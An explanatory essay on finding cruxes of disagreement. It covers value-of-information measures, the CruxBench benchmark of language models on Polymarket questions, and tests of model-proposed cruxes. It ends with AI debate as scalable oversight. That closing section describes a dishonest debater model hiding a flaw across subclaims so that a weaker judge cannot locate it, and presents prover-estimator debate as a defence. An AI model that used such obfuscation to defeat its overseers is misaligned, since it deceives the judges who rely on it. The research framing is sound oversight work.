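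That maximum depends on how uncertain a person is to begin with. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so even a perfect answer would have a low VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also report VOI as a share of each person's maximum. The takings question reaches 33% for Ana and 39% for Ben. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, each participant's own best question reached a median of about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. (The project's raw VOI figures use logarithms to base 10, so they have to be multiplied by 3.32 to give bits.)

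People don't have to supply all four numbers. Since a person's current view must equal the average of their two possible later views, the fourth number follows from the others:

p₀ = (p − qp₁) / (1 − q)

This also exposes inconsistent answers. Suppose someone gives the closure a 10% chance and a fall in pollution a 50% chance, and would raise the closure to 30% if pollution fell. Their probability for the closure if pollution didn't fall would have to be −10%, so at least one of their numbers is wrong.

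### Why a valuable answer can drive people apart

VOI measures a question's value to one person, and a question can be valuable to both sides of a dispute without bringing them together. Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that cafés would take over most of the high street after a closure. Ana would like that, and would move to 95% if it happened and 65% if it didn't. Ben would hate it, and would move to 5% if it happened and 45% if it didn't. The question is worth 0.11 bits to her and 0.17 to him, far more than the one about pollution. But if the cafés took over, they would be 90 points apart instead of 55.

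To capture this, Rosenberg and colleagues use a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. They start with how much Ana's accuracy would improve, on a logarithmic scoring rule, if she adopted Ben's view and Ben were right. They then add what Ben would gain by adopting Ana's view if she were right. For a yes-or-no claim, the sum simplifies to:

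D(a, b) = (a − b) × log₂ ( [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)] )

Here a and b are the two people's probabilities. Ana's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 in favour and Ben's 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so her odds are 12 times his. Their disagreement is 0.55 × log₂ 12, or 1.97 bits. VOD then has the same form as VOI:

VOD = D(a, b) − rD(a₁, b₁) − (1 − r)D(a₀, b₀)

The subscripts again mark each person's view after a "yes" or a "no". The symbol r is a compromise between their estimates of the probability of a "yes", calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. Ana's odds on a fall in takings are 1 to 4 and Ben's are 4 to 1, so the compromise is even odds. Their disagreement would shrink to 0.39 bits if takings fell and to 0.08 bits if they didn't, an average of 0.24. VOD is therefore 1.73 bits, or 88% of the original disagreement.

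| Question | VOI for Ana | VOI for Ben | Gap after "yes" | Gap after "no" | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would takings fall by more than 5%? | 0.24 | 0.31 | 20 points | 7.5 points | 88% |
| Would pollution fall by more than 10%? | 0.004 | 0.002 | 52.5 points | 47.5 points | 15% |
| Would cafés take over? | 0.11 | 0.17 | 90 points | 20 points | −100% |

The negative figure means the café question would be expected to double the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call such a question a divergent crux.

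The café question fails because Ana and Ben assign the same probability to the cafés coming. Learning the answer would leave them 90 or 20 points apart, which averages 55. When two people agree about how likely each answer is, the gap they should expect afterwards is at least as large as the one they have now, so VOD can't be positive, whatever the other numbers are. This is a mathematical reason for the rule that the parties to a double crux must hold opposite views on it.

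It also explains why the pollution question would remove as much as 15%. Ana and Ben expect opposite results, so at least one of them would be surprised and move slightly towards the other. Even this poor crux would do more than the best question in the AI project, which would remove only about 5%.

The AI project also produced a divergent crux in the question of whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. This was the concerned group's most informative question for 2030, and for the median pair, its answer would be expected to increase the disagreement by about 10%. The most likely answer was "no", which would make the concerned group more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

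One person can also calculate how much they expect the other to learn, by combining their own estimate of how likely each answer is with how much each answer would change the other's view. Ben expects to learn 0.31 bits from the takings figure. Ana, who is fairly sure takings will hold up, expects him to learn 0.94 bits. In the AI project, the concerned group expected the median sceptic to learn roughly 120 times as much from the question about AI evading shutdown as the sceptics expected. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that differences like this are an opportunity to bet.

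### Interviewing experts for better questions

Researchers can use these measures to compare ways of finding cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether structured interviews produce more informative questions than the ones people already forecast. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each.

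The interviewer first asked for the person's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The person then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, had at least a 10% chance, and would greatly raise that estimate. The person chose the best one, made it more concrete, and gave the estimate they would hold if it happened. The interviewer then asked them to imagine it had happened and look for another event that could happen by a later date. These steps produced a chain of events, which was drawn as a diagram while they talked.

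The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how the answer to each question would change their view of the risk. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms.

Nine of the 13 interview questions had a higher VOI than all ten platform questions. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective, reached 6.3% of the maximum on average. The best platform question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved superintelligence alignment, reached 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative,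 but that difference was not statistically significant.

This is encouraging, but the comparison was easy. Questions become popular on forecasting platforms because people find them interesting or important, and nobody had chosen these ten for how informative they would be about extinction. The study may show only that people find more informative questions when asked to. Asking the same experts for their single best question, without the chain of events, would have been a harder test of the method.

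Only eight superforecasters rated the questions, and they were mostly sceptical about AI risk. VOI depends on whose beliefs it measures, so another panel could have ranked the questions differently. For example, the experts tended to find questions about alignment more informative than the superforecasters did.

The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. Such events have low VOI even if they would change someone's mind completely, so the researchers sometimes reworded a question to make a "yes" more likely. They also regretted not asking the interviewees how likely each event was.

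Another result surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems did serious harm by 2030, for example by freezing many people's assets or keeping them from voting. The reader pointed out that such a warning might lead governments to take the danger seriously and so reduce the risk. Both can be true, because VOI measures what an event would reveal, which can differ from what it would cause. Similarly, in the high street example, if a petition by shopkeepers would lower Ana's estimate, that is because the petition is evidence about trade. Preventing it would not make the closure any better for the town.

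The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the process could take less work with language models. That would help only if models can write informative questions themselves.

### Scoring models by how far a market moves

Dai and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with *CruxBench*. They needed to see how beliefs changed on hundreds of questions, so they used Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. If a bet that pays one dollar if an event happens costs 24 cents, traders as a group consider the event about 24% likely.

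The study tested eight models on 293 of 108,101 Polymarket questions, using a random period of up to 30 days for each question. The 293 questions had yes-or-no answers, had attracted enough trading, and were not about sports, cryptocurrency or the weather.

1. The model reads up to ten news articles from before the period, without access to web search. It writes one crux, a yes-or-no question that the end of the period should settle.
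2. Another model searches the news for the answer and for when it became known. If it can't settle the crux, the crux scores zero.
3. The researchers compare the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after.

All the periods began after September 1, 2025, so that the models would not have learned the outcomes in training. In a check of about 20 cruxes from each model, people agreed with the automated answer and its timing 92.6% of the time.

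A market can't supply everything the VOI formula requires. After French police make an arrest, nobody can observe what the price would have been if they had not. Dai and colleagues therefore score the one change they can see, from a price of p before to p′ after:

score = p′ log₂ (p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂ [(1 − p′) / (1 − p)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If takings fell, Ana would drop from 80% to 30%, for a score of 0.84 bits. If they held up, she would rise to 92.5%, for a score of 0.09. Weighted by the probability she gives each outcome, the scores average 0.24 bits, which is her VOI. A single score is therefore a poor measure of one crux, but the average over many cruxes estimates how informative a model's cruxes tend to be.

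The simple fall in entropy has the same average, but it can make an important change in belief look harmful. If takings fell, Ana would learn a lot but become less certain. Her entropy would rise from 0.72 to 0.88 bits, because 30% is closer to even odds than 80% is.

### What the eight models scored

The table gives each model's average score and the average price change around the time its cruxes were settled. Random timing is the score for picking an hour of the period at random. The hindsight maximum comes from picking the hour with the largest change.

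| | Score (bits) | Average price change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| Hindsight maximum | 0.129 | 13.1 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, market movement at a randomly chosen hour would have produced nearly half the score. The highest score possible with hindsight is about eight times Claude Opus 4.6's, but no model could reach it, because many of the largest changes come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

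Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the lowest score, wrote questions that could be settled 94% of the time. The models had more trouble choosing events that would both happen and matter. About 64% of the cruxes resolved "no", usually because the event had not happened by the deadline, and the price rarely moves much in that case. Like the people in the interviews, the models often suggested events that would have been informative if they had happened.

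These scores have a correlation of 0.90 with general capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. But the correlation covers only eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and the margins of error overlap heavily, so it is much better evidence that new models beat old ones than that any model beats its neighbour in the table. When Dai and colleagues scored the same cruxes by the fall in entropy, GPT-5.4 dropped to sixth place, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to fourth, and no model did significantly better than random timing. Entropy is probably the noisier measure here, but the lead is still not secure, because it depends on which measure is used.

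Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes improved forecasts. Three other models forecast each Polymarket question twice, once from the news articles alone and once with a crux and its answer added. Seeing Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and their answers improved the models' Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, from 0.198 to 0.176 (lower is better).

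Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score somewhat, and those from models with higher *CruxBench* scores tended to help more. But GPT-5.4's cruxes helped less than expected from its score. Many of them were about whether someone would announce a plan or express an intention. Such statements can move a market without being strong evidence of what will happen.

### The Louvre jewels

Small differences in wording can greatly change a score. One Polymarket question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November, while DeepSeek V3.1 generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by then.

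On October 25, the authorities announced two arrests, and the market's estimate rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges followed four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

Dai and colleagues conclude that a good crux needs the right criterion as well as the right event. That is true for someone who wants to know when to check the news, but for someone choosing a question at the start of the period, DeepSeek's question was not 60 times worse. A "yes" to it would also have revealed that police had arrested someone. It scored badly because *CruxBench* measures only how much a market's forecast changes at the moment a crux is settled, and leaves out the changes leading up to it.

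This would be a serious problem in the high street example. If the council published takings every month during a year-long trial closure, Ana and Ben would change their views gradually, and the final figure might hardly move them. A score based only on how much their views changed on the last day would then be close to zero, even though takings were the crux.

A vague question can also score well because of news that its answer would not convey. Another Polymarket question was whether the Korean pop group NewJeans, which was in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. The crux from Llama 3.3 70B was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. When news came on November 12 that the group was returning, the price jumped and this crux scored 0.50 bits, the same as GPT-5.4's question about talks to restart the group's activities.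 But the market reacted to the group's return, which a "yes" to Llama's question would not have revealed, since a statement could just as well have announced that the group was finished.

### From a market's beliefs to two people's

Averaging over 293 questions reduces the effect of lucky timing, but it can't rule out every other cause of a price change. Unrelated news may arrive on the same day, and traders may act before or after the 24-hour periods the researchers compare. Comparing the models with random timing accounts for ordinary price movements, but it doesn't show that the crux caused the extra movement.

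The method also works only for events whose outcomes will be reported in the news within about a month, so it can't test cruxes about values, definitions, or even a shop's takings over a year. A good score shows that a model can pick informative news events, which is only part of what Ana and Ben need.

Much stronger models have appeared since Dai and colleagues chose their eight, but there seem to be no published scores for them. Newer models are awkward to test on this benchmark because their training data may include the outcomes of its 293 questions. Using questions that are still open would solve this, which Dai and colleagues leave to future work. If the link with general capability holds, newer models should do better, though eight scores are too few to predict by how much.

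The largest gap between *CruxBench* and a real dispute is that a market has only one price. Dai and colleagues' instructions to the models describe an ideal crux as one that would make two forecasters who disagree more likely to agree once they know the answer. That describes VOD, but the score measures VOI. A model could score very well by finding events like the arrival of the cafés, which would change everybody's mind and leave them further apart.

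The council could measure VOD for a model's cruxes without a market. Ana and Ben would each give a number for their current view of the closure, then two more for each crux: how likely the answer is to be "yes", and what their view of the closure would be if it were. For ten cruxes, that is 21 numbers each. The council could then rank the cruxes by how much of the disagreement each answer should remove. Including a few of the town's most discussed questions in the list would show whether the model's cruxes rank higher.

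## Checking a proposed crux with the people who disagree

The numbers Ana and Ben give for each crux are predictions about themselves, and these can be wrong. Ben may say that healthy takings would change his mind, then see healthy takings and think of another objection. If a model proposes takings as the crux, the council still needs to find out whether the dispute depends on them.

### Four checks

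1. Check the account. Ana and Ben each read the model's summary of their own argument and correct it.
2. Record beliefs separately. Before hearing which statement the model chose, each gives a probability that the closure would be good for the town, and another for each of several statements, including the one about takings.
3. Ask about each answer. Each says what they would think of the closure if takings fell by more than 5%, and if they didn't.
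4. Supply evidence. The council shows them figures from similar towns that closed a street, then asks for both probabilities again, once straight away and once a week or two later.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the account | The model has not obviously misread them | Which of their reasons matter |
| Beliefs recorded separately | They disagree about takings | Whether either view of the closure depends on takings |
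| Views under each answer | Both think takings would change their minds | Whether they are right about themselves |
| Views after evidence | A new belief about takings changes their view of the closure | Whether they have other cruxes too |

People find mistakes in a model's account of their views. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had a model take a conspiracy theory that each participant believed and restate it in one sentence. In their second experiment, 88 of 1,017 otherwise eligible people said the restatement was inaccurate. A full account of Ben's argument contains many more claims that a model could get wrong.

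The evidence check works because the earlier answers predict its result. Ana gives a 20% chance that takings would fall. Suppose the figures from other towns raise this to 60%. She said she would be at 30% on the closure if takings fell and at 92.5% if they didn't, so her view of the closure should now be:

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 92.5% = 55%

If she ends up near 55% on the closure, takings are a crux for her. If she now expects takings to fall but stays near 80% on the closure, takings are not a crux, whatever she said before. If the figures leave her at 20% on takings, the council has learned nothing about the crux, because it failed to change her belief about takings. Someone who recorded only her view of the closure could not tell the last two cases apart.

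The evidence must also be about takings alone, because a report that residents of another town were content might change Ana's view of the closure without changing her mind about takings. If the crux is about values, the council may have no evidence to offer. It could offer an argument instead, but Ana's and Ben's answers about what would change their minds may be the best check available.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

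Ana and Ben could easily say yes to a wrong crux if we showed it to them and asked whether the model got it right, though this would be much quicker. They disagree about pollution and both mentioned it, so "you disagree about whether the air would get cleaner" would sound right to them. They might also agree out of politeness, or because the proposal flatters them. Ben may prefer to think he is worried about shopkeepers than that he dislikes the council.

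For the same reason, a "no" is not conclusive. If Ben does mainly dislike the council, he may reject that as the crux even though it is correct.

### What people know about their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what influenced them, and so give whatever reason seems plausible. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. 40% chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. If people explain themselves like this, a model can win their agreement just by proposing a reason most people would find plausible.

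People can even defend an opinion they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had people fill in a paper survey about moral questions, then used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers. In this test of what psychologists call choice blindness, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. Ben might therefore accept a summary that has one of his claims backwards. The council could test for this by reversing one claim in each summary, checking whether the person who made it notices, and telling them afterwards.

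Other research is more encouraging. The shoppers were choosing between identical stockings, so their mistaken explanations reveal little about choices that people make for good reasons. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* describes a way to study such choices. People choose repeatedly between cars that differ in price, looks, horsepower and fuel economy. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, then compare the estimates with the weights the person reports.

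*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* made this kind of comparison in several studies, and the average correlation between reported and actual weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of the participants correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

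These findings can all be true, because people may know which considerations they weighed but miss influences they would not count as reasons, such as the position of a pair of stockings. A crux is usually a consideration, so the more encouraging results are more relevant. However, the participants in those studies chose between options in a controlled setting with a short list of features in front of them, while Ben formed his opinion over years without such a list. His account of his crux is useful evidence, but the council should still test it.

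### Rebutting the reason someone gives

One such test is to rebut the reason a person gives and see whether their conclusion changes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran a similar test in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo argued against what they had written over three rounds. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

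Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. The effect in the first study had not faded when the researchers contacted its participants again two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims, 127 as true and one as misleading.

These results suggest that people's beliefs depend at least partly on the reasons they state. But the statement people rated often included their own evidence, so someone who learned that a particular photograph was fake might lower their rating while still believing in the plot. In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers tested this by leaving the participant's evidence out of the rated statement. They also changed other features of the conversation, one at a time.

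| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Rated statement omits the person's evidence | 13.3 |
| Model aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Leaving out the evidence didn't shrink the effect, so people weren't just conceding a detail. Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one, but the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message, and 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

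Other experiments have found similar effects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the result to antisemitic beliefs, which have a long history of prejudice behind them. Both teams include Costello, Pennycook and Rand. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate Dutch and German team, found that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI.

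But none of this shows that the reasons people gave were their cruxes. In the standard conversation in the first *Just the Facts* experiment, only 16.5% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. The others may not have been convinced by the rebuttal, or they may have been convinced but had other reasons for believing the theory. The experiment mainly measured belief in the theory, not in each reason, so we can't tell which. The model could also use any evidence against the theory, including evidence unrelated to what the person had said.

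### Does it matter which belief the evidence addresses?

If a stated reason is a crux, rebutting it should change the conclusion more than other evidence does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, compared a tailored conversation with a fixed list of facts. They ran one experiment just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the first experiment and 6.5 points more in the second. The list lowered belief by only about one point more than a conversation about an irrelevant topic.

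The conversation had a large advantage over the list, but it also included answers to questions and advice to be cautious about early reports, which a list can't provide. Some of the advantage may come from the format. A fairer comparison would give everyone a message of the same length and style and change only the belief it addresses.

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports what may be the closest experiment in this literature to a test of cruxes. People described a deeply held attitude and the belief they considered central to it. A model then wrote an argument against either that central belief or another relevant belief that the person hadn't mentioned. A third group received a placebo. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, but rebutting the central belief changed the attitude more and for longer.

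So people's reports of what matters to them are informative. The experiment also measured the belief and the attitude separately, which the conspiracy studies did not. But people had just mentioned the central belief, so an argument against it may have felt like a better reply. Comparing it with an argument against a belief that the person had mentioned but considered unimportant would help to rule this out. The experiment also dealt with one person at a time, and the person, not a model, chose the central belief.

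The political scientist Patrick Liu describes a similar result from a political advertising experiment he ran with Yamil Velez. Ads about an issue that voters had called important raised support for a candidate by over ten points more than a generic ad that had tested well. Ads that a model tailored to voters' demographics or personality had mixed effects. Personal details seem to help much less than knowing what the person cares about.

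### False cruxes and other controls

The council needs to test other statements alongside the model's crux. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the crux is good or Ana and Ben accept proposed cruxes too easily.

The most useful decoys are plausible false cruxes, statements that sound as though the dispute might depend on them but wouldn't change either person's mind. A statement about pollution would be a good one for Ana and Ben. Obviously irrelevant decoys would make the model look better than it is, so false cruxes should match the model's cruxes in length, style, concreteness and how strongly the two people disagree about them. The council should also ask both people what they would think about the dispute if each decoy were true and if it were false, because a decoy may turn out to be a real crux.

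Another comparison uses cruxes from a different pair's dispute about the same closure. Suppose a model finds that two other residents disagree mainly about whether ambulances could get through. If Ana and Ben respond to that question as strongly as to the one proposed for them, the model may have found the town's usual argument rather than theirs. This would still help the council, but it wouldn't show that the model had understood Ana and Ben's letters. Reber and colleagues made a related comparison by shuffling the labels on lists of cruxes, but no disputants took part.

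The model's answer should also stay the same when the council makes changes that don't affect the dispute, such as putting Ben's letter first, swapping the names or rewording the sentences. If the model then finds a new crux, it was responding to the presentation. Repeated runs on the same text show how much the answer varies by chance. If the model names takings in seven runs out of ten and pollution in three, the council should know that before it pays for a survey of shops. Even if all ten answers are identical, the model may have made the same mistake each time.

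The people rating the cruxes should not know where each one came from. Liu and colleagues met this condition in their 18 real meetings. The council could mix the model's cruxes with false ones and with some from a human facilitator, and present them all in the same format and in random order.

Any evidence the council supplies should come from the same source for true and false cruxes. Across three of the conspiracy experiments, people changed their minds by about two more points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. If a chatbot presented the evidence on takings and a clerk presented the evidence on pollution, the council might end up measuring trust in chatbots.

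The tone of a rebuttal matters too. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu had a model write arguments against people's deeply held positions. People became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. In *The Fairest Test*, an essay about this work, Velez adds that mild arguments made people less certain. A rude rebuttal could therefore make a real crux look false, because the person would hold their position more firmly.

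### When the judge is a model

Testing every crux on people is slow, so researchers may want another model to judge whether a crux is correct. But that model may be biased toward one side of the dispute.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than a recording. The models could always give a neutral answer, and they mostly did when asked controversial questions directly. They took sides far more often when they had to judge a pair of answers, one for each side. The table shows how much less often they were neutral on controversial questions when judging than when answering directly.

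| The model's task | Fall in neutral verdicts, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Compare the two answers side by side | 79 to 96 points |
| Score each answer separately | 46 to 68 points |
| Judge a debate between two models | 35 to 75 points |

A judge may prefer an answer for its writing rather than its conclusion. To reduce this problem, the researchers limited answers to 100 words and alternated their order. They also found that changing the debaters barely affected how often a judge declared a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8–11% of debates, and the smallest Llama model in 62–65%. This suggests that verdicts depend heavily on the judge, although a steady rate of ties doesn't prove that the same side kept winning.

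These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more even-handed. Their task was also to compare answers rather than find a crux. But a judge that favours the closure could easily identify Ben's "mistake" about trade as the crux and overlook an equally important assumption of Ana's. The council could test for this bias by giving the judge a version in which Ana opposes the closure and Ben supports it. It should also use judges from more than one developer, and compare their verdicts with how Ana, Ben and a sample of other residents respond when they see the evidence.

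### A trial with invented numbers

Suppose the council recruits 200 pairs of residents who disagree about the closure. It shows 100 pairs a crux that a model found in their letters and the other 100 a plausible but false crux. It asks both people in each pair whether the statement is what divides them, then gives them evidence about the statement. All the results below are invented.

| | Model's cruxes | False cruxes |
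|---|---|---|
| Both people endorse the statement | 70% | 55% |
| Average change in belief about the statement after evidence | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average change in view of the closure | 8 points | 3 points |

Reporting only that residents endorsed 70% of the model's cruxes would be accurate but misleading, because they also endorsed 55% of the statements that were not cruxes. If we picked one of the 200 statements at random, the chance that it came from the model would be 50%. Learning that the pair had endorsed it would raise that chance only to 70 / (70 + 55), or 56%.

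Nor can we conclude that 70% of the model's cruxes are real. Suppose that people always endorse a real crux, and endorse the model's mistakes as often as they endorse the false cruxes. If g is the share of the model's cruxes that are real, then:

g + 0.55 × (1 − g) = 0.70

This gives g = 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. On these assumptions, about 37 of the 70 endorsed cruxes would be mistakes. But if people recognize a real crux only 85% of the time, the same results mean half of the model's cruxes are real. And if people endorse 70% of the model's mistakes because they are more persuasive than the false cruxes, the model may not have found any real cruxes. We can't tell which of these is true from endorsements alone.

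The 15-point lead is also uncertain. With 100 pairs in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. With 40 pairs in each, it would run from about −6 to 36, so the model's cruxes might be no better than the false ones.

The evidence is more informative. It changed people's beliefs about both kinds of statement by 20 points, so the council can compare how much their views of the closure changed as a result. Each point of change in belief was associated with a 0.4-point change in view for the model's cruxes and 0.15 for the false ones. For comparison, Ana estimates her own figure at about 0.6 for takings and 0.1 for pollution. The model's cruxes therefore matter more than the false ones on average, although many of them may be weak. If the closure figures had been 3 points in both columns, the council should have concluded that the model was good at writing statements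 people endorse, but that its cruxes were no more likely than the false ones to change people's minds.

### Tests that researchers have not yet run

Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people on both sides of the AI debate what they would think given different answers to a set of questions, but people, not models, wrote the questions. Koçak and colleagues had students check the arguments that models extracted, but did not ask the podcast guests about the results.

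No published study of crux-finding appears to have shown two people in a real dispute a crux proposed by a model and asked each what they would conclude under each possible answer. Nor does any appear to have given people evidence on such a crux and checked whether their conclusions changed, or compared the model's cruxes with plausible false ones or with cruxes from another pair's dispute.

Some of this checking would take little extra work. In the meetings Liu and colleagues studied, participants had already confirmed which hidden disagreements were real. The researchers could also have asked each person what they would have decided if the other's interpretation were correct, which would have shown how many of those disagreements mattered.

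## Using cruxes to help a weaker judge oversee stronger models

Sometimes the two sides of a dispute are AI models that know more than the person who has to choose between them. Suppose the council asks two models whether closing the high street would hurt trade, and they write 60-page forecasts that reach opposite conclusions. A council clerk can't check the economics in either forecast. But if the forecasts differ only because one model assumes 400 free spaces in the edge-of-town car park on a Saturday and the other assumes 50, the clerk can go and count the free spaces.

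Scalable oversight methods let a person or a weaker model, called the judge, supervise a more capable model. A crux could make the judge's work much easier, but the clerk's count settles the matter only if the forecasts really depend on the car park and don't share some other mistake.

### Debate as a search for one checkable step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Each model gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

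Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes the step where the function calls a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

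This kind of search can be fast, because each exchange can rule out a large part of the argument. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count them all. So the debater also has to say how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. If the two counts add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The debater then splits that half the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

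Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes working out who would win many complex games. In their much simpler experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that couldn't see the picture. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% after a six-pixel debate. It was only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start, probably because a dispute is hard to narrow if one side can keep changing its claim.

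The judge may not even need to understand the terms in the disputed step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows until the debaters agree on three statements about "free functors" and dispute only whether a fourth follows from them. Someone who knows some mathematics but has never heard of a functor might be able to check that inference.

Not every argument narrows to a single point like this. Cara supports the closure for six independent reasons, and refuting one of them barely changes her view. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater can win by refuting a single point, so an opponent could defeat Cara's argument by attacking its weakest reason. To prevent this, they have debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They acknowledge that people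 often find such arguments hard to judge.

### When nobody can point to the flaw

In the debate about primes, the opponent has to know which half of the count is wrong, and a dishonest debater can sometimes make that impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

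The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these ten claims must be false, and that claim is the crux, but neither debater can tell which one it is. If the opponent picks a range at random, the dishonest debater divides it into ten again. After three rounds, the opponent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked a range that contains the factor.

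Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it came up in experiments in which people debated physics questions.

In response, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each claim is true, not find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this within the chosen claim until they reach something the judge can check. The prover's reward increases with the size of the error it exposes.

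In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false, so it will probably choose a true one, and the estimator will be wrong by only ten points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

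The cost is that some honest arguments lose too. To win, an honest prover needs an argument that is stable, which means that small doubts about its claims don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ (rho). If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most this probability of being wrong:

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

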